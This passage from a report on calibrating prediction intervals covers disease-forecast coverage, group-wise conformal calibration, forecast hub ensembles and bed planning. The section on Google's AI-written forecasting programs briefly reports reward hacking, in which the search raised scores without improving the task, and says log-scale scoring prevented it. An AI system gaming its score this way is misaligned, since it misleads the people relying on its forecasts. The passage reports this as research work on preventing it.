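| 7 days | 95.6% | 96.2% | 87.9% | 47% |
| 14 days | 95.0% | 97.0% | 87.9% | 103% |

Coverage across all counties makes the intervals look better than they are, because more than 70% of counties had recorded at most two deaths by May 1, and a count that stays at zero is easy to cover. The 87.9% figure is more relevant to hospitals and is still above 83%. The results for May 11 to June 20 are also useful evidence, because the team had settled nearly all of the method before then.

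The intervals were less informative than their coverage suggests. Suppose a county has recorded 100 deaths and 10 more are expected in the next week. An interval of the median width is about 50 deaths wide and can't go below 100, so it could include anything from no new deaths to about 50. This vagueness is harder to see in a forecast of cumulative deaths, because most of the deaths in the total have already happened.

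Sudden jumps in reported deaths caused many of the misses. Philadelphia recorded 2 new deaths between April 28 and May 3, then 201 on May 4. Between April 11 and May 10, coverage was below 80% in 198 counties, and many of the worst-hit among them had a similar jump. On April 14, New York added 3,778 deaths that it had earlier listed as probable. The forecasts a week later were far too high, and the errors then widened the intervals for the state's counties.

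The non-profit organization Response4Life used the forecasts to decide which hospitals most urgently needed medical supplies. The team divided each county's deaths among its hospitals in proportion to their number of employees. Each hospital then received two percentile ranks among all US hospitals, one for deaths so far and one for deaths forecast over the next seven days. The average of the two put it in a low, medium or high category. This calculation used only the point forecasts, so a forecast of 20 deaths counted the same whether its interval was wide or narrow. The supplies that reached hospitals are therefore evidence that the forecasts were useful, but they don't show whether the intervals were useful too.

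### Why the intervals lag at turning points

Rules that rely on past misses give intervals that are too narrow when an epidemic accelerates and too wide after it peaks. For example, a rule with a 90% target could add 45 admissions to the interval's half-width after a miss and subtract 5 after a hit. The table shows this rule applied to the first six weeks of a wave.

| Week | Forecast error | Half-width | Result | Half-width in the next week |
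|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 50 | Hit | 45 |
| 2 | 80 | 45 | Miss | 90 |
| 3 | 130 | 90 | Miss | 135 |
| 4 | 190 | 135 | Miss | 180 |
| 5 | 160 | 180 | Hit | 175 |
| 6 | 60 | 175 | Hit | 170 |

Every interval misses in weeks 2 to 4, when the hospital most needs a reliable upper limit. By week 6 the interval is almost three times as wide as it needs to be, and it narrows by only 5 admissions a week. If none of the remaining 24 intervals miss, coverage for the season is 27 out of 30, or 90%.

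A quiet summer can leave prediction intervals too narrow when the next wave starts. With adaptive conformal inference and a step of 0.05, 20 consecutive intervals that contain the observed value raise the working error rate from 0.1 to 0.2. The autumn intervals then start from the 80th percentile of past errors instead of the 90th, and most of those errors come from weeks with little influenza. The five-day window of the county forecasts drops a peak much faster, but it also drops the last wave before the next one starts.

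Longer horizons add to the delay. A four-week-ahead forecast issued on November 1 applies to November 29. If its interval misses the observed value, the forecaster has already issued three more weekly forecasts with the old width, and the first wider interval applies to December 27. *TREA-Net* (2026), a model for dengue, produces 90% intervals eight weeks ahead and updates its record of errors as new data arrive. In charts for four states in Malaysia and Mexico, the intervals contain nearly all the later observations. At the start of an outbreak, however, the latest errors would come from forecasts at least eight weeks old.

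An interval has to respond to something other than its own misses if it is to widen in time. The scorecaster for California used data from other states, and the neural network can use web search data. A model such as Flusion, whose quantiles already spread out in midwinter, gives the correction a better starting point. All three approaches depend on warning signs that preceded large errors in the past, and a new strain may not produce them.

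Forecasters can at least show the lag by reporting coverage separately for weeks when cases are rising quickly. In the example above, that coverage would be 25% for the first four weeks, compared with 90% for the whole season.

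## Coverage on average and coverage for each group: hospitals and countries

Prediction intervals with the right average coverage can still miss the outcome too often for one group of patients, just as they can during one period of an epidemic. Suppose a model's 90% intervals contain the outcome for 60% of patients over 80, who make up a tenth of the population, and for 93.3% of everyone else. The average coverage is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 93.3% ≈ 90%, but the intervals miss the outcome for 40% of the older patients, four times the intended rate.

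Marginal coverage is the probability that the interval contains the outcome, averaged over everyone. Conditional coverage is the same probability for people with particular characteristics, such as a given age and diagnosis. Split conformal prediction, which takes its threshold from a model's errors on a calibration set, guarantees only marginal coverage. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25.

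### Warfarin doses

A less extreme version of this occurs with warfarin, a blood thinner whose safe dose varies about tenfold between people. Barmandah, Bawazir and colleagues (2026) predicted the weekly dose from clinical and genetic data in *Beyond Mean Absolute Error*. Their conformal 90% intervals contained the true dose for 89.8% of 1,207 test patients. The table shows some of the groups, labelled as in the dataset.

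| Group | Patients | Coverage | Conformal width (mg/week) | NGBoost width (mg/week) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American | 24 | 62.5% | 38.1 | 49.1 |
| Black or African American | 52 | 69.2% | 37.7 | 46.7 |
| Black | 73 | 82.2% | 37.8 | 47.2 |
| White | 493 | 91.3% | 37.7 | 37.7 |
| Japanese | 170 | 95.9% | 37.6 | 26.7 |

The individual groups are small, and only the first two fall significantly below 90% after a correction for testing 18 groups. But the dataset splits Black patients across these three labels and a fourth with five people. The intervals covered 114 of these 154 patients (74%), compared with about 92% of everyone else. Chance would rarely move coverage by more than 5 points in a group of that size.

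The conformal method gave everyone a margin of about 19 mg either way, although the size of the errors differs between groups. When the team tested a model on groups left out of training, the average error was 12.0 mg for patients labelled Black, 9.4 mg for White patients and 6.7 mg for Japanese patients. The genetic data also lack several variants that affect the dose mainly in people of African ancestry. NGBoost, the boosting method that predicts a spread for each case, gave Black patients wider intervals and raised coverage in the first three groups to 79.2%, 86.5% and 90.4%, with 89.0% overall.

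### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every patient

Ideally, an interval would have 90% coverage for every possible combination of inputs. Vladimir Vovk, Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman proved that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data.

Suppose a patient's age, weight and blood pressure are recorded so precisely that nobody else matches them exactly. Outcomes for patients like this one may resemble those of their neighbours, or the outcome may always be 1,000 within a tiny region around these measurements. If the region is small enough, the data almost certainly include nobody from it, so the method produces the same interval in both cases. A method that guarantees 90% coverage for such patients, whatever the truth, must therefore include 1,000 in its interval at least 90% of the time. The same is true of every other number, so the expected length of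 the interval is infinite.

Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee is achievable, such as 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. One crude way to do this is to give everyone a 99.5% interval. Even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would amount to at most 0.5%/10% = 5% of its members. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better if the guarantee must hold for every group of at least that size, however arbitrary.

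A forecaster can avoid this result by assuming that outcomes change smoothly with the inputs, so that data from similar patients help predict each patient's outcome. The other option is to choose a limited number of groups in advance, such as hospital types or income groups. Each group appears many times in the data, so the forecaster can measure the errors within it.

### Length of stay in US hospitals

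*Adaptive Conformal Prediction via Bayesian Uncertainty Weighting for Hierarchical Healthcare Data* (Amiri Shahbazi, Baheri and Azadeh-Fard, 2026) compared three kinds of prediction interval for the length of hospital stays. It used 61,538 admissions to 3,793 US hospitals in 2019, with a median stay of 3 days and a mean of 4.9. Three random forests made the predictions in sequence. The first used the patient's characteristics, the second predicted the remaining error using information about the hospital, and the third predicted the error still left using information about the region.

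The conformal intervals used the 95th percentile of the errors on a separate calibration set of admissions as the margin for every patient. The Bayesian intervals used a normal model around the forests' predictions, with an adjustment for each hospital and region, and its posterior distribution gave a standard deviation σ for each patient. The combined method divided each calibration error by that patient's σ, took the 95th percentile of these ratios, and multiplied it by a new patient's σ to get that patient's margin.

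| | Conformal | Bayesian | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, all admissions (target 95%) | 95.0% | 14.1% | 94.3% |
| Average width (days) | 16.3 | 0.75 | 16.0 |
| Coverage by hospital size, ownership and location | 93.5–95.3% | 11.0–15.8% | 93.5–95.3% |
| Coverage, four less uncertain fifths | 96.2–99.7% | 12.7–15.5% | 93.9–97.1% |
| Coverage, most uncertain fifth | 81.7% | 12.7–15.5% | 90.9% |

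The study also reports Bayesian coverage of 37.9% to 40.6% in four US regions. These regions contain all 61,538 admissions, so average coverage across them can't be 14.1%. The regional figures probably come from a different calculation.

The conformal and combined intervals reach their coverage by being wide. For a predicted stay of 4.9 days, the conformal interval runs from 0 to about 13 days. For the least uncertain fifth of patients, the combined method's intervals are 13.2 days wide, 21% narrower than the conformal ones. For the same prediction, such an interval still runs from 0 to 11.5 days after negative values are cut off. The study suggests that these narrower intervals allow precise planning, which seems optimistic when half of all patients stay between 2 and 6 days.

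### A good ranking with the wrong scale

The Bayesian σ averaged 0.19 days, while the typical (root mean square) error of the predictions was about 6 days. A 95% interval extending 1.96 × 0.19 days on each side of the prediction is 0.75 days wide, which matches the table. The intervals seem to include only the uncertainty about the average stay, which is small with tens of thousands of admissions, and not the variation between patients. Adding noise of 6 days would raise the standard deviation to √(0.19² + 6²), or about 6.0 days, and make the interval more than 23 days wide.

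The study describes σ as including variation between patients, but a value of 0.19 days can't include it. The intervals' poor coverage is therefore evidence that σ omits this variation, and only weak evidence about Bayesian intervals in general. The study recalibrated σ with isotonic regression, which raised its average to 2.71 days. Bell-curve intervals based on that value would be about 10.6 days wide, so the 14% coverage must come from the values before recalibration.

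Even a σ that is far too small can be useful if it ranks patients correctly by expected error. Suppose three patients have σ values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 days, and errors for patients like them are typically 3, 6 and 9 days. The ranking is correct, but intervals based on σ alone would be far too narrow. If the 95th percentile of error divided by σ is 60, the combined method gives margins of 6, 12 and 18 days. The calibration errors set the overall scale of the margins, and σ determines only how they vary between patients.

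In the hospital data, σ ranked the errors poorly. Its rank correlation with error size was 0.04 before recalibration and 0.24 after, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. This limits how much the combined method can help. In the most uncertain fifth of stays, its intervals still missed 9.1%, almost twice the intended 5%, while the conformal intervals missed 18.3%. Checking coverage by hospital type would not have revealed either problem, because each type includes both easy- and hard-to-predict stays.

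It is also unclear how the combined method gained nine points in that fifth, since its intervals there averaged 17.0 days, only one day wider than the conformal ones. The method could have done so by narrowing the intervals of the easier patients within the fifth and widening those of the hardest, but the study doesn't report whether it did.

### A separate threshold for each group

The usual remedy is group-wise calibration, also called Mondrian conformal prediction. The forecaster trains one model on everyone but sets each group's threshold using only that group's calibration errors. Romano, Barber and colleagues showed in *With Malice Towards None* (2019) that the usual coverage guarantee then holds within a group if a new patient is exchangeable with earlier patients in that group.

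A test of the method used a 2016 survey of 15,656 people to predict how much medical care each person used, on a logarithmic scale. With one threshold for everyone, 90% intervals covered 92.0% of non-white people and 87.1% of white people, and all had a width of 2.91. With a separate threshold for each group, coverage was 90.4% for non-white people and 90.2% for white people, and the widths were 2.74 and 3.15. White people needed wider intervals because the model's errors were larger for them. With a model that predicts quantiles, a single threshold gave more even coverage, at 90.5% for non-white people and 89.4% for white people.

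Amiri Shahbazi and colleagues suggest separate thresholds for each fifth of patients, ranked by uncertainty, but did not test them. They had almost 2,000 calibration admissions per fifth, which should be plenty. Separate thresholds for each hospital would be impossible, because a 95% interval needs at least 19 calibration admissions to have a finite width. The average hospital had 16 admissions in the data, of which two or three were in the calibration set.

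When a group has just over the minimum number of calibration cases, its threshold is finite but unstable. With 32 cases and a 90% target, the threshold is the 30th smallest error, so it depends heavily on a few unusual cases. The group's true coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points for 355 cases.

In *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, Rafe and Das (2026) divided 4,591 Americans into 12 groups by race and education and predicted answers to a survey question about artificial intelligence. Calibrating each group separately increased the average gap between the best- and worst-covered groups from 13.5 to 14.7 percentage points. It also slightly increased the average size of the prediction sets, from 3.24 to 3.28 of the five possible answers. The sets grew by 0.44 answers in a group with 45 calibration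 cases and shrank by 0.03 in the largest group.

Rafe and Das conclude that separate calibration does not reliably fix uneven coverage, but their measure overstates the differences between groups. The test groups were as small as the calibration groups, so observed coverage in the smallest would vary by about 5 points even with perfect intervals. The gap between the best and worst of 12 such groups would be large by chance alone. Averaged over 100 random splits of the data, group coverage with a single threshold ranged only from 86.7% to 92.3%. Separate calibration raised coverage for the worst-covered group, Black college graduates, from 86.7% to 92.5%.

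One compromise is to move each group's threshold towards the overall one. For a group with n cases, Rafe and Das gave the group's own threshold a weight of n/(n + 50), which is 0.39 for 32 cases and 0.88 for 355. If the smallest group's own threshold were 20 and the overall one 12, the compromise would be about 15. The sets grew less than with separate thresholds, but the gap stayed about the same as with a single threshold, at 13.3 points. The compromise has no coverage guarantee.

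Separate calibration doesn't have to widen the intervals on average. With 32 cases and a 90% target, a small-sample correction moves the conformal threshold to the 94th percentile of the errors. *Null-Corrected Conditional Coverage in Materials Property Prediction* (2026) attributes the extra average width of separate calibration to this correction. When the study used the same percentile for both methods, the average width on one dataset was 78 with separate thresholds and 94 with a single one.

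### Life expectancy across income groups

In *A multi-stage stacking framework for accurate and interpretable life expectancy modeling* (2026), Chinthaginjala, Tera and colleagues checked coverage for groups of countries. They combined several boosted-tree models to predict life expectancy in 193 countries from 2000 to 2021, using 150 health and economic indicators. They randomly assigned 70% of the 22,050 rows to training, 15% to calibration and 15% to testing, then computed split-conformal intervals.

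| Country group | Coverage of 95% intervals | Average width (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 94.8% | 5.61 |
| Lower-middle income | 95.3% | 5.24 |
| Upper-middle income | 95.1% | 5.09 |
| High income | 95.0% | 4.88 |
| All | 95.0% | 5.19 |

Coverage was very even across groups, but the interval widths don't match the method the study describes. That method adds the same margin of 2.59 years on each side of every prediction, so every group's intervals should be 5.19 years wide. The team may have calibrated each group separately, but the study doesn't mention it. The margin is also larger than the 1.8 years by which global life expectancy fell between 2019 and 2021, so a country's life expectancy could fall that much and stay within its interval.

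Repeated data from the same countries weaken the check considerably. The 193 countries and 22 years give only 4,246 combinations of country and year, so each has about five rows on average. Some are probably separate figures for men and women, since sex is one of the inputs. If each combination has five rows, there is a 99% chance (1 − 0.3⁴) that the training data include at least one of the other four rows for a test row's country and year. They usually include rows for the years before and after too. The model also relies on the country, which it represents by the average life expectancy in that country's other rows. This input had more than five times as much influence as the next.

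The random split makes the calibration and test rows exchangeable, so the 95% coverage holds for a row missing at random from this table. A ministry is more likely to need a prediction for a country with no reliable figures, or for next year. The study tested the model on regions left out of training, on 2019–2021 after training on earlier years, and on a separate World Bank dataset. The typical error rose from 1.07 years to 1.41 for Africa, 1.39 for 2019–2021 and 1.51 for the World Bank data. The study reports no coverage for these tests.

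The margins, 1.66 years for 90% coverage and 2.59 years for 95%, allow a rough estimate of coverage in Africa. If all errors there were 1.32 times as large (1.41/1.07), a margin of 2.59 years would cover the same share of them as a margin of 1.96 years covers of the original errors. That share is between 90% and 95%, so there would be up to twice as many misses as intended.

The misses may also fall on the same few countries. If the model's prediction for a country is 3 years too high in 2010, it will probably be too high in 2011. Intervals that missed every row from ten countries and none from the other 183 would still have about 95% coverage. Each income group contains far fewer independent cases than rows, so 94.8% coverage for low-income countries is weaker evidence than it looks.

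Calibrating on whole countries would give a better test. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) proposes this for any grouped data, assuming that the groups are exchangeable with each other and that the cases within each group are too. Every calibration group has the same total weight, however many rows it contains, and the guarantee applies to a case from a new group. Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, give the threshold for K calibration groups as the (1 − α)(K + 1)/K quantile of the weighted errors.

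With 50 calibration countries and a 95% target, the threshold would be the 96.9th percentile, so the study has enough countries for a finite interval. The hospital study has more than enough hospitals to do the same, and could test whether its intervals reach their target coverage in hospitals not used for training or calibration. It couldn't do this for regions, because a 95% interval is infinitely wide with fewer than 19 calibration groups. Predictions for future years need a different test, which calibrates on years after the training period and tests on years after those.

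## How the intervals held up in use: the American and European forecast hubs

Teams submit their quantiles to the forecast hubs before anyone knows the outcome, so they can't tune their models to the weeks they are scored on. The hubs' records therefore show how far officials could have relied on the intervals at the time.

The model behind a live record can change during the season. In 2024–25, the influenza model from Carnegie Mellon's Delphi group started as an average of typical past seasons and a straight-line trend. In December the group added a regression on past admissions, and in January it added another that used emergency department visits (Delphi, 2025). The season's score covers all of these versions, so a health department can't tell from it how the final version would have done in November.

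### Combining the teams' quantiles

CDC publishes the FluSight ensemble as its official influenza forecast. For every place, week and quantile level, the ensemble takes the median of the values from the models that teams put forward for inclusion. If five teams' 0.9 quantiles for Ohio are 180, 190, 210, 240 and 900, the ensemble's 0.9 quantile is 210.

A hub could also take the mean of the quantiles, as Flusion does with its three components, or use a linear pool, which averages the teams' probabilities. If three teams give chances of 50%, 10% and 0% that admissions will be at most 100, the pool gives 20%.

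Suppose three teams forecast next week's admissions with bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 20. The table shows the combined 95% intervals when their medians are 100, 150 and 200, and when the third team mistakenly submits 1,000 instead of 200.

| Rule | Medians of 100, 150 and 200 | Medians of 100, 150 and 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the quantiles | 111 to 189 | 111 to 189 |
| Mean of the quantiles | 111 to 189 | 377 to 456 |
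| Linear pool | 71 to 229 | 71 to 1,029 |

The pool is wider because it allows for any one team being right. Its lower end must have 2.5% of the probability below it. Only the first team gives any real probability to values that low, and it has a third of the weight, so the lower end is that team's 7.5% quantile, 71.

Averaging the teams' quantiles never gives a larger variance than the pool. Both forecasts have the same mean, so the one with the larger average square has the larger variance. At each quantile level, the first rule squares the average of the teams' values, while the pool averages their squares. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. In the first column, the variance is 400 for the averaged quantiles and 400 + 1,667 = 2,067 for the pool, where the extra 1,667 comes from the disagreement between the teams.

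The extra width is unnecessary if each team is calibrated, but if most are overconfident, it brings coverage closer to the target. The two kinds of ensemble scored similarly in FluSight's 2023–24 season, probably because the teams' medians were much closer together than in this example.

The median protects the ensemble from a faulty submission, but it also means that a few teams that correctly forecast a surge can't move the ensemble's upper limit far. With an odd number of teams, that limit reaches the outcome only if more than half of the teams' upper limits do. Delphi's *Recent scores* (2026) tracks the official median rule alongside a linear pool and trained versions of the mean and the median.

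### Ten seasons of scores

*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) compared the types of model that teams entered in ten seasons between 2014–15 and 2024–25. No type consistently performed best. In the six seasons up to 2019–20, when teams forecast influenza-like illness, statistical models generally did better than machine learning models and mechanistic models, which simulate how an infection spreads. In the four later seasons, when teams forecast hospital admissions, there was no consistent difference. Machine learning improved over the same years that the target changed, so the comparison can't show which change removed the difference.

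The labels are also rough. In its 2023–24 evaluation, CDC counted a model as artificial intelligence or machine learning if its description included "lightGBM", "neural" or "Bayesian". A Bayesian regression with a few coefficients would be grouped with a large neural network. If the ten-season review used similar labels, its finding is weak evidence about black-box models in particular.

Ensembles performed better overall, and CDC's own ranked among the top forecasts every year. Part of the reason is that the loss of an averaged quantile is never larger than the average of the separate losses. For example, if two teams' 0.9 quantiles are 180 and 260 and the outcome is 230, their quantile losses are 45 and 3, an average of 24. The mean of the two quantiles is 220, which has a loss of only 9. An ensemble that averages quantiles therefore always has a WIS at least as good as its members' average.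 The best single member may still beat it, but nobody knows in October which team that will be. The median rule lacks this guarantee but protects against outliers.

Hines and colleagues also found that teams with more years in the challenge forecast more accurately, and the association was statistically significant in four seasons. Teams may improve with experience, or those with poor forecasts may be more likely to drop out.

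### Coverage in four winters

*Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* gives the official ensemble's coverage for its 95% intervals.

| Season | 1 week ahead | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks | Worst week, 1 week ahead | Worst week, 4 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 89.3% | 86.1% | 85.2% | 83.3% | 75% | 62% |
| 2022–23 | 85.8% | 81.6% | 78.8% | 77.9% | 29% | 15% |

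In the worst week of the 2022–23 season, in late November, the one-week-ahead intervals contained the outcome in only about 15 of 52 places. If misses were independent and coverage were 95%, the intervals would miss in two or three places in a typical week. They missed in about 37 that week because admissions rose steeply across much of the country at once, towards a national peak of 26,600 in early December. Coverage reached at least 90% in 20 of the season's 31 weeks, a larger share than in the previous season (10 of 18), but average coverage was lower because of a few very bad weeks.

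From October 2022 to January 2023, only one forecast, based on human judgment, had 95% intervals that covered more than 80% of outcomes. It did not meet the criteria for the full-season evaluation, so its advantage may not have lasted. Results varied widely among the models with machine-learning components. One ensemble had 82% coverage and a relative WIS of 0.73, better than the official ensemble's 0.77. Another model had 61% coverage and a relative WIS of 0.98.

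An ensemble of simple time-series models from the University of Massachusetts was the exception to the general overconfidence. Its 95% intervals covered 97% of outcomes in 2021–22 and 89% in 2022–23, compared with 86% and 81% for the official ensemble. Its 50% intervals were too wide, covering 71% and 63%. Its relative WIS was slightly worse than the official ensemble's, at 0.85 against 0.82 in the first season and 0.80 against 0.77 in the second, but a hospital that plans around the upper limit might well accept that in exchange for safer limits.

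The 2023–24 season was easier to forecast. In CDC's evaluation, nine models, including the official ensemble, had 95% intervals that covered more than 90% of outcomes. The ensemble also beat the flat baseline in every state, which no rule for picking a single model could have guaranteed. Coverage was still lowest at the national peak, in the week ending December 30, 2023, and the ensemble's national 50% intervals missed both the rise in November and the decline in January.

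In the much larger epidemic of 2024–25, most models' 95% intervals were again too narrow. Delphi found that even the 50% intervals had coverage between 40% and 60% for only about a quarter of forecasters. COVID-19 forecasts were better calibrated, though their intervals also tended to be too narrow.

Delphi also divided each state's season into a rise, a peak and a decline, and defined the peak as the period between the first and last weeks with at least half of the maximum admissions. Every model's WIS was about twice as bad at the peak as in the other two phases. This is partly because the WIS is measured in admissions, so a 10% error adds more to it when admissions are high. Coverage isn't affected by scale in this way, however, and the low coverage at the peak in 2023–24 suggests that the intervals were also worse there.

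One of Delphi's simplest models pooled data from all states and predicted, for each week, the range seen in past seasons. Its 90% intervals had 90% coverage, but its forecasts were otherwise quite inaccurate.

### RespiCast in 26 European countries

The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control launched RespiCast, the first European hub for respiratory diseases, in 2023. Teams forecast primary care rates of influenza-like illness and acute respiratory infection one to four weeks ahead. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2025) covers the winters of 2023–24 and 2024–25 in 26 countries.

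The ensemble had a better WIS than both the flat baseline and the individual models in most countries and forecasting rounds. Its prediction intervals were generally reliable but tended to be too narrow, particularly in certain countries. Relative errors were also consistently higher in some countries than in others, so the European average is a poor guide for a single health ministry.

The ensemble's advantage shrank in certain weeks. The evaluation suggests four likely causes: fewer participating teams, the course of the epidemic, noisier data and delays in reporting. With few teams, the combined forecast can change abruptly when one is absent. For example, if three teams' upper limits are 180, 200 and 420, the median is 200, but it jumps to 310 if the first team skips a week, even if the epidemic has not changed. The American ensemble was less vulnerable to this because it had a median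 of 20 models a week in 2021–22 and 15 in 2022–23.

### Counts that change after the forecast

Reporting delays can make an interval miss even if the model is good. Suppose a state's true admissions over three weeks are 60, 80 and 100, but the third figure first appears as 80 because some hospitals report late. The epidemic seems to have levelled off, and a model that extrapolates from recent counts will forecast too low.

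An error in the latest count can greatly reduce coverage. For example, a forecast with a standard deviation of 20 admissions might have 95% coverage when it starts from the correct count. If the latest count is 20 too low and the forecast shifts down by the same amount, coverage falls to 83%. If the count is 40 too low, coverage falls to 48%. The interval's width doesn't change, so readers can't tell from it that coverage has fallen.

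After the 2024–25 season, Delphi ran one of its influenza models twice, once with the data available on each forecast date and once with the latest, corrected data. The corrected data improved the score by about 20% and also improved coverage. The gain came while admissions were rising and at the peak. The two versions did about equally well during the decline, possibly because an undercount makes a forecast too low, which matters less when admissions are about to fall.

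No forecaster can have the corrected data in time, so 20% is the most this model could gain from better handling of revisions. Delphi tried to get some of that gain by replacing suspect recent counts with its own estimates, but this made the influenza forecasts worse and was "a coin toss" for COVID-19. Hospitals' under-reporting is fairly consistent within a state, so it should be possible to correct, but some unusual revisions changed a state's whole trajectory for a couple of weeks. It may be safer to use the revision history to widen the interval in places where the latest counts are often wrong.

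The corrected data made no significant difference to Delphi's COVID-19 forecasts, which surprised the group. Another analysis of COVID-19 admissions in the same season reached a very different conclusion about revisions.

### Forecasting programs written by AI

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that wrote forecasting models for the American COVID-19 hub. The system starts with a program that forecasts admissions. A language model rewrites the program, the system runs the new version and scores its forecasts, and a search procedure chooses which version to rewrite next. For each forecast date in 2024–25, the team ran this search on the six preceding weeks and used the program with the best WIS.

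The resulting forecasts had an average WIS of 26, against 29 for the official ensemble. The team also gave the system short descriptions of eight models that other groups had entered, and its versions of six of them scored better than the originals.

In this retrospective study, the Google team used data as they stood on May 1, 2025, after hospitals had corrected many of the counts, while the hub's teams had only the first reports. *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (Bracher and Funk, 2026) grouped the forecasts by how much the latest count later changed. In the table, a relative WIS below 1 means that Google's forecasts beat the ensemble.

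| Later change in the latest count | Share of forecasts | Google's WIS relative to the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |
| All forecasts | 100% | 0.89 |

Where revisions hardly changed the count, the two performed equally well. The nine combinations of state and week with the largest revisions, out of 1,430, accounted for 20% of Google's advantage. The forecasts for December 28, 2024, alone accounted for 28%, and holiday counts are especially prone to revision. Bracher and Funk conclude that leaked information explains nearly all of the 11% improvement.

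Their evidence is strong, but they grouped results by the size of the revisions and did not rerun Google's programs on the original counts. Weeks with large revisions may differ from other weeks in ways that also affect the comparison. Delphi did rerun a COVID-19 model and gained almost nothing from corrected data, although its model may depend less on the latest count than Google's did. The middle rows of the table also show a gain of 5% to 10% where revisions were moderate, which could come from leakage, a better model or both.

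A live test avoids the problem, and Google ran one in 2025–26. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ensemble of AI-written models consistently matched or beat the CDC hubs' ensembles for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). According to Bracher and Funk, Google's ensemble topped the leader boards for all three diseases. They see no conflict with their own analysis, because the Google team had revised the method and a model's relative performance can change markedly from year to year.

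One revision combined many programs instead of selecting the best one. Six weeks of past scores are a noisy basis for choosing a single program, so this change may explain much of the live success. In retrospective experiments, Martinson and colleagues also found that scoring programs on a logarithmic scale during the search prevented reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing the intended task better. A separate automated judge checked that each program followed the scientific theory it was supposed to implement.

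The result comes from one season, and a model can rank high on the WIS even when its intervals are too narrow, as Influpaint did. Still, the result shows that a team can now produce competitive probabilistic forecasts for several diseases without building each model by hand. This matters most for new pathogens and districts too small to attract modelling teams.

### The winter of 2025–26 and the forecasts of late 2026

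The live test took place in an unusual season. A new branch of influenza A(H3N2), subclade K, differed noticeably from earlier strains in how antibodies recognize it. It made up more than 90% of the season's H3N2 viruses, according to slides from the National Adult and Influenza Immunization Summit (2026). *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) links it to unusually early influenza activity in northern countries.

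The American hub's accuracy fell during the rise in admissions, and CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of January 14, 2026* (2026) advised readers to interpret the forecasts with greater caution. That week's ensemble gave a range of 7,800 to 43,400 admissions for the week ending January 31, and CDC described the trend as stable or uncertain. Admissions had already peaked by then, but forecasters could not yet be sure of it. The interval was too wide for hospitals to rule out either a rapid decline or a second wave.

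CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* compares the season with the outlook the agency issued in August 2025 and does not score the hub's weekly intervals. Influenza peaked in the week ending December 27, 2025, at 13.3 hospitalizations per 100,000 people, and the season was moderately severe, as CDC had expected. For COVID-19, CDC had expected a peak similar to or higher than the previous winter's 4.2 per 100,000, but the actual peak was 2.0. Its scenario models got the timing of the peak about right but overestimated its size. CDC lists several possible reasons, including immunity from a large summer wave and fewer tests in hospitals.

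Participation in FluSight has grown since then. According to CDC, the January 14, 2026, ensemble combined 36 forecasts from 29 groups, and the December 2, 2026, ensemble combined 53 from 43 groups. Flusion and Google's AI-written ensemble were among them. Adding models makes the median less sensitive to any one team, but it helps less if the new models resemble the old ones. Several of the newer models have names ending in "QR", which suggests quantile regression, and models trained on the same few winters are likely to miss the same surges.

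The 53 forecasts also start from the same counts, which are probably too low until missing hospital reports arrive. CDC's list of places where fewer than 80% of hospitals had sent complete data for the latest week grew from 27 in mid-January 2026 to 35 in early December. The December list covered Thanksgiving week, which may explain part of the increase.

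## From interval to decision: beds, tests and supplies

A hospital that receives a forecast interval still has to choose one number of beds. The best number depends on the forecast and on how harmful it would be to have too many beds or too few. The forecast hubs score intervals without reference to any particular decision, so a model's rank doesn't measure how well a hospital would have done by using its intervals to plan beds.

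### Choosing a quantile from costs

Suppose an idle bed costs one unit a week and a missing bed costs nine. The hospital plans for x beds and considers adding one more. Let F(x) be the probability that x beds are enough. The extra bed stands idle with probability F(x), which costs 1, and otherwise prevents a shortage, which saves 9. The expected change in cost is

F(x) − 9 × (1 − F(x)) = 10 × F(x) − 9

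Suppose a missing bed costs nine times as much as an idle one. If a hospital has x beds, adding another lowers the expected cost as long as F(x), the predicted probability that it will need at most x beds, is below 0.9. The hospital should therefore add beds until it reaches the 0.9 quantile of predicted demand. If a missing bed costs r times as much as an idle one, the hospital should use the r/(r + 1) quantile instead. A ratio of 4 gives the 0.8 quantile, and a ratio of 19 gives the 0.95 quantile.

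The hospital's cost is ten times the quantile loss at the 0.9 level. Flusion's developers trained their trees on the same loss. Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, write the level as 1 − C/L, where C is the price of a unit and L is the loss from each unit of unmet need. In the example, C is 1 and L is 10, because a bed still costs 1 when it fills. The WIS averages the quantile loss over many levels, so it rates a forecaster for a mixture of planners with different cost ratios. Its weights make it approximate a standard statistical score and don't reflect any particular health decision.

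### The cost of an overconfident quantile

Suppose the number of beds a hospital needs each week follows a bell curve with a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 40. A forecaster gets the mean right but states a standard deviation of 21. The stated 0.9 quantile is 177 beds, which is really the 0.75 quantile, so a hospital that provides 177 beds runs short in 25% of weeks instead of 10%.

| Plan | Beds | Weeks with a shortage | Average missing beds | Average idle beds | Average weekly cost |
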